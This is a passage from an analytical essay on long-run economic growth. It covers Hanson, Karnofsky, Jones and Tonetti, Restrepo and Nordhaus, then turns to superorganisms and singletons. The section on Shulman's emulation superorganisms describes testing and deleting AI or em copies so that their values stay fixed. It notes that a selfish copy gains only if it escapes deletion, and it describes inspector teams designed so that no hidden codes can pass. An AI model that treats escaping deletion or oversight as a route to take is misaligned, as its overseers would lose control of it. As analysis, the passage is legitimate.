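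If the pattern of past modes holds, however, an even faster mode should come next. No mode on record has given way to a permanently slower one. Hanson expected a slowdown because growth must run into physical limits. Even if the next mode doubled only every two years and lasted for 20 doublings, more than any before it, it would be over in 40 years. He thought it very likely that growth would reach fundamental limits within a few decades of that at most.

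Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* argues that growth would eventually slow after a faster era. Even if total income doubled only once a century, it would rise by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible when our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Discovery would also slow, because by then people would already know almost everything worth knowing. But population could keep growing. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, have far more children than their neighbours, and eventually they would outgrow the economy unless a strong central power stopped them. Income per person would then fall back to near subsistence, where it was for most of history.

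Our distant descendants would therefore have more in common with our hunting ancestors than with us. Like those ancestors, they would live in scattered societies with slow growth, little wealth and rare contact with strangers, though Hanson thinks they would be basically happy. The present is the exception, which he calls the "dream time" after the Aboriginal Australian idea of a period that set the values and laws of society. Growth is now fast, the world is closely connected, and people are rich enough to act on false beliefs without suffering much for it. His main example of behaviour that can't last is rich people having few children.

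The claim that growth must slow is much better supported than the claim that everyone will be poor. The second claim holds only if people or machines remain free to multiply for a very long time. One reader of the essay replied that whoever is in charge would restrict reproduction wherever it caused problems. A civilisation that did so could stop growing while still rich.

Hanson has also become less confident of a smooth return to slow growth. In *Dreamtime drift*, written nearly 15 years after the original essay, he admits he had thought too little about how culture might change during the dream time and how painful it might be to return to behaviour that can last. More recently, he has warned that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless they find better ways to adapt. That pattern is closer to Bostrom's recurrent collapse than to a single fast era followed by a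 long calm.

### Karnofsky's version

Karnofsky's argument from the number of atoms in the galaxy doesn't depend on emulations or growth modes. He adapted it from a post on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson writes, and applied it to ordinary growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3×10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Even travelling at the speed of light, people couldn't leave the galaxy in that time, so each of its atoms would have to support several economies as large as today's. Faster growth would reach this limit sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years.

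Some readers objected that creativity might keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* addresses this objection. If he is right about the limit on growth, growth at today's pace can't last as long as farming already has. This century would then be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing in all of history, past and future, unless collapses allowed growth to restart.

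Karnofsky agrees with Hanson that the present is a brief episode, but he leaves open whether growth will fade into stagnation, accelerate until it hits the limits, or stop in a catastrophe. He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run. The atoms argument can't settle which outcome is most likely, since it puts a ceiling on growth without showing how civilisation gets there. In Karnofsky's terms, Hanson's future is an explosion followed by stagnation.

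### Is a series of faster modes a singularity?

Hanson's modes may not be an alternative to runaway growth. Roodman objects that if one revolution follows another, each faster than the last, the result is a singularity even though growth within every mode is exponential. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose each mode lasts for eight doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before. If the next mode doubles every two weeks, it lasts 16 weeks, the one after that about 18 hours, and the third about seven minutes. Infinitely many modes fit into little more than 16 weeks. The speed-ups and growth in Hanson's table correspond to a scale exponent B of about 0.9 in the general growth equation, compared with 0.55 for Roodman's curve, so on average growth accelerates even more sharply in Hanson's series.

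But this singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, requires an infinite series of faster modes, which Hanson called "quite unreasonable" to expect. The limits of physical production would probably end the series early. If the pattern continued after the two-week mode, the economy would double in a little over two hours in the next mode and in less than a minute in the one after. Factories that take weeks to copy themselves can't grow that fast, so each step would need a new way of making things, with equipment that copies itself far faster. Roodman is right that nothing in the pattern of past modes makes growth stop accelerating, so Hanson's forecast of a single fast era, or perhaps a few, rests on the limits to growth and on how soon the economy would reach them.

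## The case for slow growth and stagnation

Hanson expects growth to slow after a very fast era. Many economists doubt that such an era will come, or think it could take most of a century. Their best evidence is how little earlier inventions changed the pace of growth. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Computing is the most striking case, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out in a review of Jones's recent article. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth stayed at about 2%.

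Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI would then be the latest of these, and would keep growth at 2% for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with the progress it produced across industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips at the pace of Moore's law had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the productivity of research had fallen by a factor of 41. Growth is the product of the two, so it fell to a little over half its earlier rate. These figures count against Solomonoff's assumption that a fixed number of researchers could sustain Moore's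 law.

Even if new ideas keep getting harder to find, growth in the number of researchers can still prevent stagnation. In Jones's 1995 equation, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses λ = 1 and β = 3, taken from Bloom and colleagues' work. With those values, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing when technology is improving by 2% a year, that rate falls to 1% within about 17 years and is below 0.3% after a century.

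Human-level AI would remove the shortage of researchers. With these values the returns ratio is only a third, but growth would still explode (with B = 1/3) in the combined loop described earlier, where machines also build more machines. The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas can therefore prevent an explosion only if something else limits the supply of machine researchers.

### How one slow task limits the rest

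A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The quality of its other parts made no difference. Kremer built an economic model on this idea in 1993.

The arithmetic is simple if output is the harmonic mean of many equally important tasks. Suppose every task starts at a level of 1 and that nine tenths of them improve by a factor of x while the rest stay the same. Output is then

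Y = 1/(0.9/x + 0.1)

If nine tenths of the work in production becomes 10 times faster and the rest doesn't speed up, output rises 5.3-fold. If that share becomes 100 times faster, output rises 9.2-fold. Even an infinite speedup would raise output only tenfold, because the slow tenth would still limit production. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the early improvements.

This example assumes that nobody changes jobs. If people did all the tasks at first and those replaced by machines could move freely into the remaining tenth, ten times as many people would work on those tasks, and output would rise a hundredfold. After that, output could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks or their numbers grew.

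Economists measure how badly one slow task hurts with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 1/2. Below 1, every task is essential. At 1 or above, making a single task infinitely productive is enough to make output infinite. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of the economy infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

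(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinite software would raise output by only about 2% if σ is 1/2. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Infinite productivity there would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and more than threefold if it is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly. The calculation also ignores any faster research that AI might bring, although people could be weak links there too. Jones gives the example that people still decide which matrices to invert, even though computers do the inverting very quickly.

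### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links have mattered in the past. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. To find out how many tasks firms had already automated, the economists had ChatGPT write long lists of essential tasks in several industries and estimate, year by year, how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

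Combining these estimates with official statistics, they found that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes from handing tasks to something that keeps getting better quickly. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would have been lost. (Total factor productivity is output growth that more labour and capital don't explain.)

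They call their use of ChatGPT "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then simulated a future in which automation and research speed each other up. In one version, machines keep improving as they have in US business generally. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Each version has three possible endings.

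| The last tasks | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do everything | Growth explodes, but looks the same as in the other two cases for 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth reaches 2.5% in 2075 and approaches 19% much later | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
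| People always do about 3% of tasks | Growth rises for decades, then falls to about 0.5% | Growth rises faster, then falls to about 0.5% |

The final 0.5% is the rate at which people themselves get better at tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose this number partly by introspection, so it is much less certain than the general result that people's own rate of improvement eventually determines the growth rate.

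In the middle row, the outcome depends on the total strength of the feedback, which they call Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is

Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. The calibration to US business gives Φ = 0.95, and with population growing at 1% a year, income per person eventually grows at 19%. A small change in Φ makes a large difference: at 0.9, long-run growth is 9%, and at 0.8 it is 4%. If the population stops growing, it is zero. The same model can therefore support a forecast of very fast growth or of stagnation, depending on small differences in a number estimated from past automation and on how many children people have.

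The calibration to computing gives Φ = 2.06, well into the explosive range. A one-equation approximation predicts a blow-up 23 years after the start. In the full model it takes about 40 years, because weak links hold output back until machines have taken over almost all of them. With this calibration, projected growth in 2040 rose from just under 10% in the March 2026 draft to 13% in the version that Jones presented in May.

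Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30% by then. The blogger's main objection is that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a century in which engineers automated tasks one at a time, whereas AI systems now learn skills that transfer between tasks. If general-purpose robots match human workers around 2030, as the blogger expects, σ soon stops mattering, because the remaining weak links are no longer human. The objection is a good reason to distrust the slow calibration, but the date for robots is more doubtful, because it assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work.

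*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links. But the two sides agree on more of the theory than their forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes at either speed if machines eventually do everything. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon that could happen.

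### Work that growth can do without

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops this assumption and divides work into "bottleneck" work, which is necessary for unlimited growth, and "supplementary" work, which isn't. He assumes that AI can do any valuable work given enough computing power (compute). As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work forever. Restrepo suggests that much of the work people do for a living today could be supplementary, according to Fortune (2026).

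Output in this economy eventually becomes the sum of what compute and people contribute, and wages settle at the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If compute can do nine times the work of the whole human workforce, people earn about a tenth of total income. If compute then grows a hundredfold, they earn about a tenth of 1%. Their share of income approaches zero as compute grows, though their wages needn't fall.

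Growth then depends on how fast compute expands. If compute grows by 20% a year, output ends up growing at about the same rate, and if compute stops expanding, growth stops too. The model therefore gives little reason to expect stagnation unless something prevents people or machines from building more computers. In the model, even a long list of jobs that only people will ever do implies slow growth only if growth needs those jobs.

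Physical work is the most likely bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from Moravec's observation that skills people find effortless, such as grasping objects and moving around, are often harder for machines than mathematics. In Bara's example, machines need ten million times as much computation for an hour of physical work as for an hour of cognitive work. If compute grows by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92, and people earn half of all income in the years between.

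The 92-year figure is unreliable as a forecast. Bara appears to use a figure for the world's computing capacity per second as if it were per year, and correcting this alone would shorten the wait to about 6 years. But his example also has only about half a million full-time workers. With three billion workers and the corrected computing figure, the wait would be about 50 years.

In Bara's model, output would keep growing at about 10% a year, half the rate of compute, even if machines could never do physical work and physical labour neither grew nor improved. This is because he assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between cognitive and physical work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, where the elasticity is 0.3, the same permanent need for human physical labour would eventually reduce growth to about 0.5% a year. Whether the last human tasks slow growth or nearly stop it therefore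 depends on how well other things can substitute for them.

### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics might show early signs if growth were about to take off. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used "singularity" loosely to mean growth above 20% a year, and proposed six tests. In a working version of the paper with data up to about 2015, the US economy passed two of them. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

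Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the tests every month, and the table includes its results for July 2026.

| What would happen before a takeoff | Nordhaus's result | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: about 1 | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed | No break from recent levels |
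| Capital receives a rising share of income | Passed, but takeoff only around 2100 | Still rising |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed | Not tracked, because the ratio might fall instead |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Passed, but takeoff over a century away | Rising |
| More and more productivity growth escapes the statistics | Failed | Not tracked, for lack of regular data |

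The Lab adds other measures, including interest rates and electricity generation. Of its 12 indicators, it rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and it finds "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years, and the Lab counts a continued rise as evidence, so neither necessarily indicates a recent acceleration.

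Productivity is the most direct test of whether a takeoff is under way, and it provides the weakest evidence for one. US output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, total factor productivity grew by just 0.07% after adjusting for how intensively firms used their equipment and workers.

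The tests are better at showing that a takeoff hasn't happened than at showing that it is far away. Commenters in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, objected that he relied on a small amount of short-term data. A more basic problem with his dates is that he extended a trend in a straight line, when the hypothesis he was testing is that such trends speed up. He calculated when capital's share of income would reach 80% if it kept rising by about half a percentage point a year.

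A takeoff could also fail his third test. In the middle row of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share stays a little over a third even in the version where growth explodes. Machines take over more tasks, which raises their share, but they also become cheaper, which lowers it.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is usually the slowest, because it requires new skills, habits, rules and ways of organising work. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Safety requirements slow adoption further where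 mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

History supports the argument that AI's economic effects will take time to arrive. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, by Jones's estimate, and self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. But a 50-year delay matters little over a path that may last thousands of years. Jones also thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

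Human-level AI would also weaken the reasons for the delay. With earlier technologies, people had to learn the new methods and reorganise the work themselves. Machines that can do all intellectual work could redesign a business or start a new one to compete with it. They couldn't as easily change a law that requires a human doctor, judge or director to approve each decision. If such laws covered essential work, that work would remain a weak link for as long as the laws lasted, however capable the machines became.

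### Fewer people and cultural drift

Stagnation may also have causes that have little to do with technology, such as population decline. Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) considers what happens if people keep having fewer than two children each, as they already do in most rich countries. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. If the population shrinks instead, so does the number of researchers, and knowledge levels off while humanity slowly dies out.

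His 1995 equation shows how low the limit on technology could be if the number of researchers shrinks. Suppose technology is improving by 2% a year when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1% a year. With λ = 1, all future research equals 100 years of work by the original number of researchers. If β is 3, technology never exceeds about 1.9 times its starting level. Even if β is zero, so that ideas never get harder to find, the limit is about 7.4 times the starting level.

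Hanson offers a deeper explanation, which he calls cultural drift. He argues that cultures stay well adapted only if there are many of them, if those with harmful habits tend to fail, and if neither habits nor circumstances change too quickly. But over the last few centuries, thousands of local cultures have merged into a few large ones that increasingly resemble each other. Famine, disease and conquest now rarely destroy a culture, and habits change much faster. Values can therefore drift in a harmful direction for generations before anything corrects them.

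Hanson's main example is again low fertility. He expects it to shrink the world's population and economy until innovation almost stops. He also expects small, high-fertility groups such as the Amish to grow until they replace today's dominant culture. The fall in fertility is well documented, but the general theory is much harder to test, because there is only one global culture to observe and no agreed way to tell a harmful change in values from a good one.

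Machines that can do research would break the link between birth rates and new ideas. In Hanson's own em economy, factories make the workers, so human fertility has almost no effect on growth. A shrinking population can still cause stagnation if it slows research so much that human-level AI never arrives. Cultural drift could continue after human-level AI arrives, since a society run largely by machines would also have values and institutions that might go wrong. However, Hanson's best evidence concerns how many children people have.

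### If machines can do every task

Full automation removes the human weak link and leads to the economy of machine workers described earlier, in which doubling the machines doubles output. Davidson and colleagues found that even before full automation, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

Human-level AI doesn't guarantee full automation, because machines could do all intellectual work while people still had to do much of the physical work. Growth might be modest during that period, though billions of AI engineers could be working on better robots. If they succeeded quickly, the weak-links argument would apply to the first few decades but have little bearing on the long run.

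Land, energy, minerals and the time that experiments take could also be weak links, limiting growth even in an economy of machines. The harmonic-mean example applies to them too. If a tenth of essential tasks depended on something that nobody could increase or use more efficiently, output could never rise more than tenfold. Stagnation after full automation would then depend mainly on physical limits, which might not restrict growth until the economy was vastly larger than it is now.

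People may also want other people to do some things, such as caring for the old, teaching small children or playing professional sport, even if machines could do them better. This could make growth look slow in the statistics, because national accounts weight each part of the economy by what people spend on it. If consumers spent nine tenths of their income on human services that never improved and a tenth on machine-made goods whose output grew by 30% a year, measured growth would be about 3%.

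## The case for a merger into one superorganism

The growth forecasts so far depend little on how people and machines organise themselves, but organisation could decide where growth leads. Hanson, for example, expects our descendants to multiply until they are poor again, unless a strong central power stops them. Some writers think advanced civilisations will coordinate so closely that they act as one organism. Such a civilisation could control its population much as a body controls its number of cells.

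The main evidence comes from biology. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described the "major transitions" in the history of life. In many of them, organisms that had reproduced on their own could afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Single cells became plants and animals, and solitary insects became colonies of ants, bees and termites. Since this has happened several times, it might happen to people or to thinking machines.

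### How cells became bodies

Such transitions are difficult because cheaters have an advantage. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell explain in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995) that every member of a group benefits from cooperation, but a free rider who contributes nothing benefits most. Free riders therefore leave more offspring, and cooperation breaks down. By one count they quote, 17 of 23 groups of single-celled organisms evolved multicellular forms, but only plants, fungi and animals evolved specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

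Three things made bodies stable. First, a body's cells normally come from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so a liver cell spreads its own genes by helping the whole body to reproduce. Second, division of labour makes the cells depend on one another. Third, bodies suppress cells that multiply at the body's expense. Only eggs and sperm pass genes to the next generation, so a cancer cell usually dies with the body.

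Insect colonies reached a similar result by another path. Ant colonies probably began when daughters put off having young and helped their mother instead. Each daughter would have gained by becoming fertile, but she also gained by keeping her sisters sterile. Workers spread a scent from the queen that suppressed fertility, and they ate eggs their sisters laid. Once sterility was reliable, a worker could pass on her genes only if the whole colony did well, and specialised castes of workers and soldiers could evolve. The conflict never quite disappeared. If a bee colony loses its queen, previously sterile workers start competing to reproduce.

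Human societies have an elaborate division of labour but no sterile castes. Heylighen and Campbell call people "profoundly ambivalent" social animals, because each person's interests keep conflicting with the group's. Societies restrain cheats in other ways, but all of them have weaknesses. Neighbours can watch each other only in small groups, shared moral beliefs drift apart in large ones, and markets need someone to enforce contracts. Laws also need enforcers, and no state can afford a police officer for every citizen. A civilisation that became a true superorganism would need a much more effective way to restrain cheats.

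### A planet joined by networks

Heylighen later became more optimistic. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he argues that world society is already alive in an abstract sense, because people and their machines together produce more people and more machines. Mines, refineries and transport form its metabolism. Computer networks are becoming its nervous system, or "global brain".

The idea of a global brain is older than the internet. Undark's *Book Review* (2026) connects a new case for an AI-powered global brain with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Heylighen's history, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, separates three versions: society as an organism, a universal system of knowledge, and a new level of consciousness. His own model doesn't require the planet to be conscious.

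Specialisation drives the process. A firm that concentrates on one task usually does it better than a firm that does everything, but it comes to rely on its suppliers and customers. As firms adapt to one another, the economy becomes more efficient and harder to leave. Cheap transport and communication speed this up. They also help diseases, computer viruses and financial panics spread, which creates a need for global control.

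Heylighen described how the web could learn to provide some of that control. If many people read one page soon after another, the link between the two pages would grow stronger, and unused links would fade. The brain strengthens connections between nerve cells in a similar way. A program could then start from the pages most relevant to a problem and follow the strongest links to others. In an early prototype, the words "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office". Later systems would also choose and carry out actions, and people would eventually connect their brains directly to the network.

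P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* summarises a 2013 article in which Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence would be spread across all people and artefacts rather than contained in a single AI system. More recently, the philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that language models may be early components of a global brain, according to MPCR Lab's *Schneider*.

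Heylighen expected most of his predictions to come true within 10 to 20 years, or by 2027 at the latest. Software that learns associations from what people read and write has gone far beyond his prototype. The automated tunnels he thought might deliver goods to every city basement don't exist, but that is a minor failure. A more serious one is his expectation that global communication would help produce a worldwide consensus on values. Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, sees "quite the contrary". Disagreement over which values are universal has grown, and Ronfeldt now thinks separate, competing superorganisms are more likely.

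Networks can connect people without giving them common interests. Unlike a nerve cell in a brain, a person on a network may gain a great deal by deceiving the others. Heylighen and Campbell observed that people prefer to communicate with those who share their beliefs, which strengthens the differences between groups.

Heylighen's best reply is that a bloc of countries that cuts itself off loses trade and technology, and even slightly slower progress eventually leaves it far behind. He thinks this is why the weaker side in the Cold War had to open up. This is a good reason for rival blocs to keep trading and copying each other's inventions, but they could do both while remaining rivals.

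Another objection is that societies don't reproduce. Heylighen answers that a childless aunt is still alive, and that societies sometimes do have offspring, since Britain's colonies became independent countries much as a plant's offshoots grow their own roots. Even if this shows that a society can count as living, it is harder to explain how one would become well coordinated. Natural selection improved bodies over hundreds of millions of years because badly coordinated ones left fewer descendants. It can't improve a world society in this way, because there is only one. This is why Heylighen and Campbell doubted that nations would inevitably unite. They also noted that groups cooperate most readily against an outside threat, which a united world would lack.

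Heylighen later answered that the parts of a network adapt to one another without any selection of the whole. This can explain efficient supply chains, but not what restrains cheats. He himself gives the example of the former Soviet states, where markets were slow to produce growth, perhaps because people couldn't rely on contracts or fair dealing.

Many people dislike the idea of a superorganism because it reminds them of totalitarian states. Heylighen replies that such states worked badly because their planners ignored feedback, and that a healthy superorganism would leave its members plenty of freedom. Ant colonies, for example, find food more efficiently if some ants stray from the trail. He compares humanity to a sponge, whose cells can survive alone as well as together. This independence makes the global brain more appealing, but also a much looser union than a body or an ant colony.

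### Copies that accept deletion

Copied minds could match the biological conditions much more closely. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related brain emulations (the "ems" of Hanson's forecast) whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that such groups would out-compete ordinary societies.

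The first advantage is productivity. People work much better when they are rested and interested. A superorganism could save an em in its best state, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer projects, the superorganism could save a new state after an em had learned the job.

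Copying would also make training far more effective. A superorganism could teach a million copies of the same em by different methods, keep the best as a template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test altered versions of the em's software in the same way, even if most alterations caused mental illness.

The third advantage is trust. The group could put copies through staged situations and inspect their software until it knew what they wanted. Experience might later change a copy's values, so members would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies. Any number of workers could then share the same known motives.

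An em might accept deletion for several reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not personal identity. On such a view, losing one copy and replacing it with another saved the night before might be no worse than forgetting an evening. Other ems might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as some soldiers accept death. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. That question involved only one successor, so it is weak evidence of how people would feel about many copies. But few people would need to agree, because copies of one willing and capable person could supply billions of workers.

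Competition would then drive out independent ems. In Hanson's example, copying drives an independent em's wage down to the $1 an hour that its hardware costs. If a member of a superorganism does twice as much work on the same hardware, its group can afford to pay up to $2 an hour in rent. As the group expands, it bids up the rent or drives down the price of work, and the independent em can no longer cover its hardware costs. A 5% advantage would have the same effect more slowly. A superorganism could also limit its own copying to keep its earnings high, without needing patents or courts to stop unauthorised copies.

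A country could outlaw all this, but it would then have to compete with countries that didn't. Suppose the economy doubles every four weeks in a country that allows superorganisms and every five weeks in one that bans them. If they start at the same size, the first economy is six times as large after a year and 37 times as large after two. With doubling times of 15 and 18.75 years, which differ by the same proportion, the first economy would take 195 years to become six times as large as the second. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger if growth is as fast as Hanson expects.

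He adds a darker military advantage. If a country could destroy its enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of its own inhabitants, ordinary people would have every reason to avoid such a war, but a superorganism that could quickly replace its lost members might accept it.

The table compares copied minds with the other cases.

| | Shared descent | Who reproduces | What restrains cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
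| Cells in a body | Same genes, from one egg | Eggs and sperm | Cheating cells usually die with the body |
| Ants in a colony | Close relatives | Mainly the queen | Workers keep each other sterile |
| People in a society | Mostly distant relatives | Almost anyone | Custom, law and markets |
| Copied minds | Same saved state | The template | Testing and regular deletion |

The template works like a separate reproductive line, because working copies leave no descendants. A copy that turns selfish therefore gains nothing lasting unless it escapes deletion. Superorganisms would also compete with one another, so selection could act on them. On these points, the analogy with biology fits copied minds better than a planet of networked people.

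The argument is weakest on learning. Deletion keeps values from drifting, but a worker that never changes can't benefit from experience. To use what its workers learn, the group must save new templates, and every new template might have different values. Frequent testing would help, though competition might leave too little time for it. Shulman himself warns that rivalry could force superorganisms to adopt risky changes that make minds more productive but might also drive them insane or alter their values.

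Shared values also don't guarantee good decisions. Orders and reports lose accuracy as they pass through a large organisation, even if everyone in it wants the same thing. Copies would probably misunderstand each other less than strangers do, because they start with the same memories. But they would also share blind spots, and a flaw in the template would appear in every copy.

Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), the abstract of a talk by Shulman, applies the argument to intelligent software in general, not only brain emulations. Trained programs, like emulations, are easy to copy, reset and delete. Developers would have to train them to accept deletion, which could be easier or harder than finding a person to emulate who is already willing to accept it.

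### From many superorganisms to one

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats Shulman's paper as support for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. But the kind of competition Shulman describes could leave several superorganisms, each as selfish towards the others as nations are today, and merging them into one would take a further step.

That step would end in a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it would control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

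A singleton could form in several ways. One country, company or machine might gain a large enough technological lead to stop anyone else from catching up. Countries might agree to form one after a disaster, as they founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. All advanced cultures might come to share the same basic values. Or a moral code might spread because its followers favour each other. Once enough people followed it and could detect violations, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join.

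Shulman suggests how superorganisms that distrust each other could reach an agreement. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and every inspector could raise a public alarm. Messages out of a team would be short and public, to prevent hidden codes. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state so they couldn't take military secrets home. The same methods could supply one inspector for every other resident, which would remove the usual limit on how closely a state can enforce its laws. If more and more superorganisms joined, the result would be a singleton.

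Shulman accepts that such close surveillance could produce a permanent totalitarian state. But a singleton need not be a tyranny or a single mind. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue many different goals, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and that people hardly notice in daily life. A singleton therefore need not be a superorganism, since its members could be as independent as the citizens of a liberal democracy.

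All singletons could solve problems of global coordination. They could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and stop evolution from favouring harmful traits. They could also limit the number of people or copies, which would prevent the return to poverty that Hanson predicts. But a bad singleton would make the whole civilisation suffer, and there would be no better-run country to overtake it, take in its refugees or set an example.

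Bostrom thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. The trend is real, but those groups grew partly because they had rivals, and the last merger would have to happen without any. Technological change could also push either way, since better surveillance would help a central authority while better encryption would make some kinds of control harder. (Whether central control would actually win, and how long it might last, depends on the balance of power between competitors.)

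### Many intelligences with different views

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, also compare society to an organism, but think it will survive only if it stays diverse. They imagine a future in which people, machines and hybrids of the two live by many different worldviews. Each worldview is made of separate modules, such as beliefs, values and ways of working, so one group can borrow a module from another without adopting the rest. People could belong to several groups at once and leave them easily, and fluid alliances would replace nation states.

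Veitas and Weinbaum mainly argue that tight control makes a complex system fragile. As the world becomes more connected, a small failure can spread everywhere before anyone understands it, and central planners rely on models of a world that has already changed. Evolution adapts to surprises through many small experiments, most of which fail and do little damage, while the successes spread. They compare this to a ship lost at sea that sends out small boats in different directions. If each of 20 boats independently has a 10% chance of finding land, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

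They support this with the example of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it ran on about half of the world's web servers. But a failed software project harms almost nobody, and other experiments could do far more damage. Veitas and Weinbaum themselves warn that a single person might one day build a nuclear device or a deadly virus.

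Decentralised systems also tend to develop centres. The authors admit that the internet began as a network of roughly equal computers and came to depend on a few giants such as Google and Facebook, though they hope newer technologies will reverse this. Heylighen and Campbell describe a similar tendency in old laboratory experiments, in which groups of five people had to assemble the best poker hand from their cards. Groups that passed all messages through one person did best, and groups whose members could all talk to each other gradually moved towards the same arrangement. These experiments are weak evidence about how to run a planet, but they do suggest why people keep creating central coordinators.

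The World of Views also assumes that technology will remove most competition over resources, so that people no longer have to fight for survival. This may be true if populations stay small. But if minds can copy themselves easily, their numbers could grow until hardware and energy became scarce again, and Shulman's superorganisms would then have the advantage.

Someone would therefore have to limit copying and prevent attacks. Veitas and Weinbaum reject world government as unworkable, but they want a common platform that keeps society running and protects the conditions of abundance. A platform strong enough to restrain any group that threatened the others would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with great diversity inside it. If the platform were weaker, the diversity would last only until a group was both willing and able to take over the rest.

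## The case for burnout or a chosen steady state

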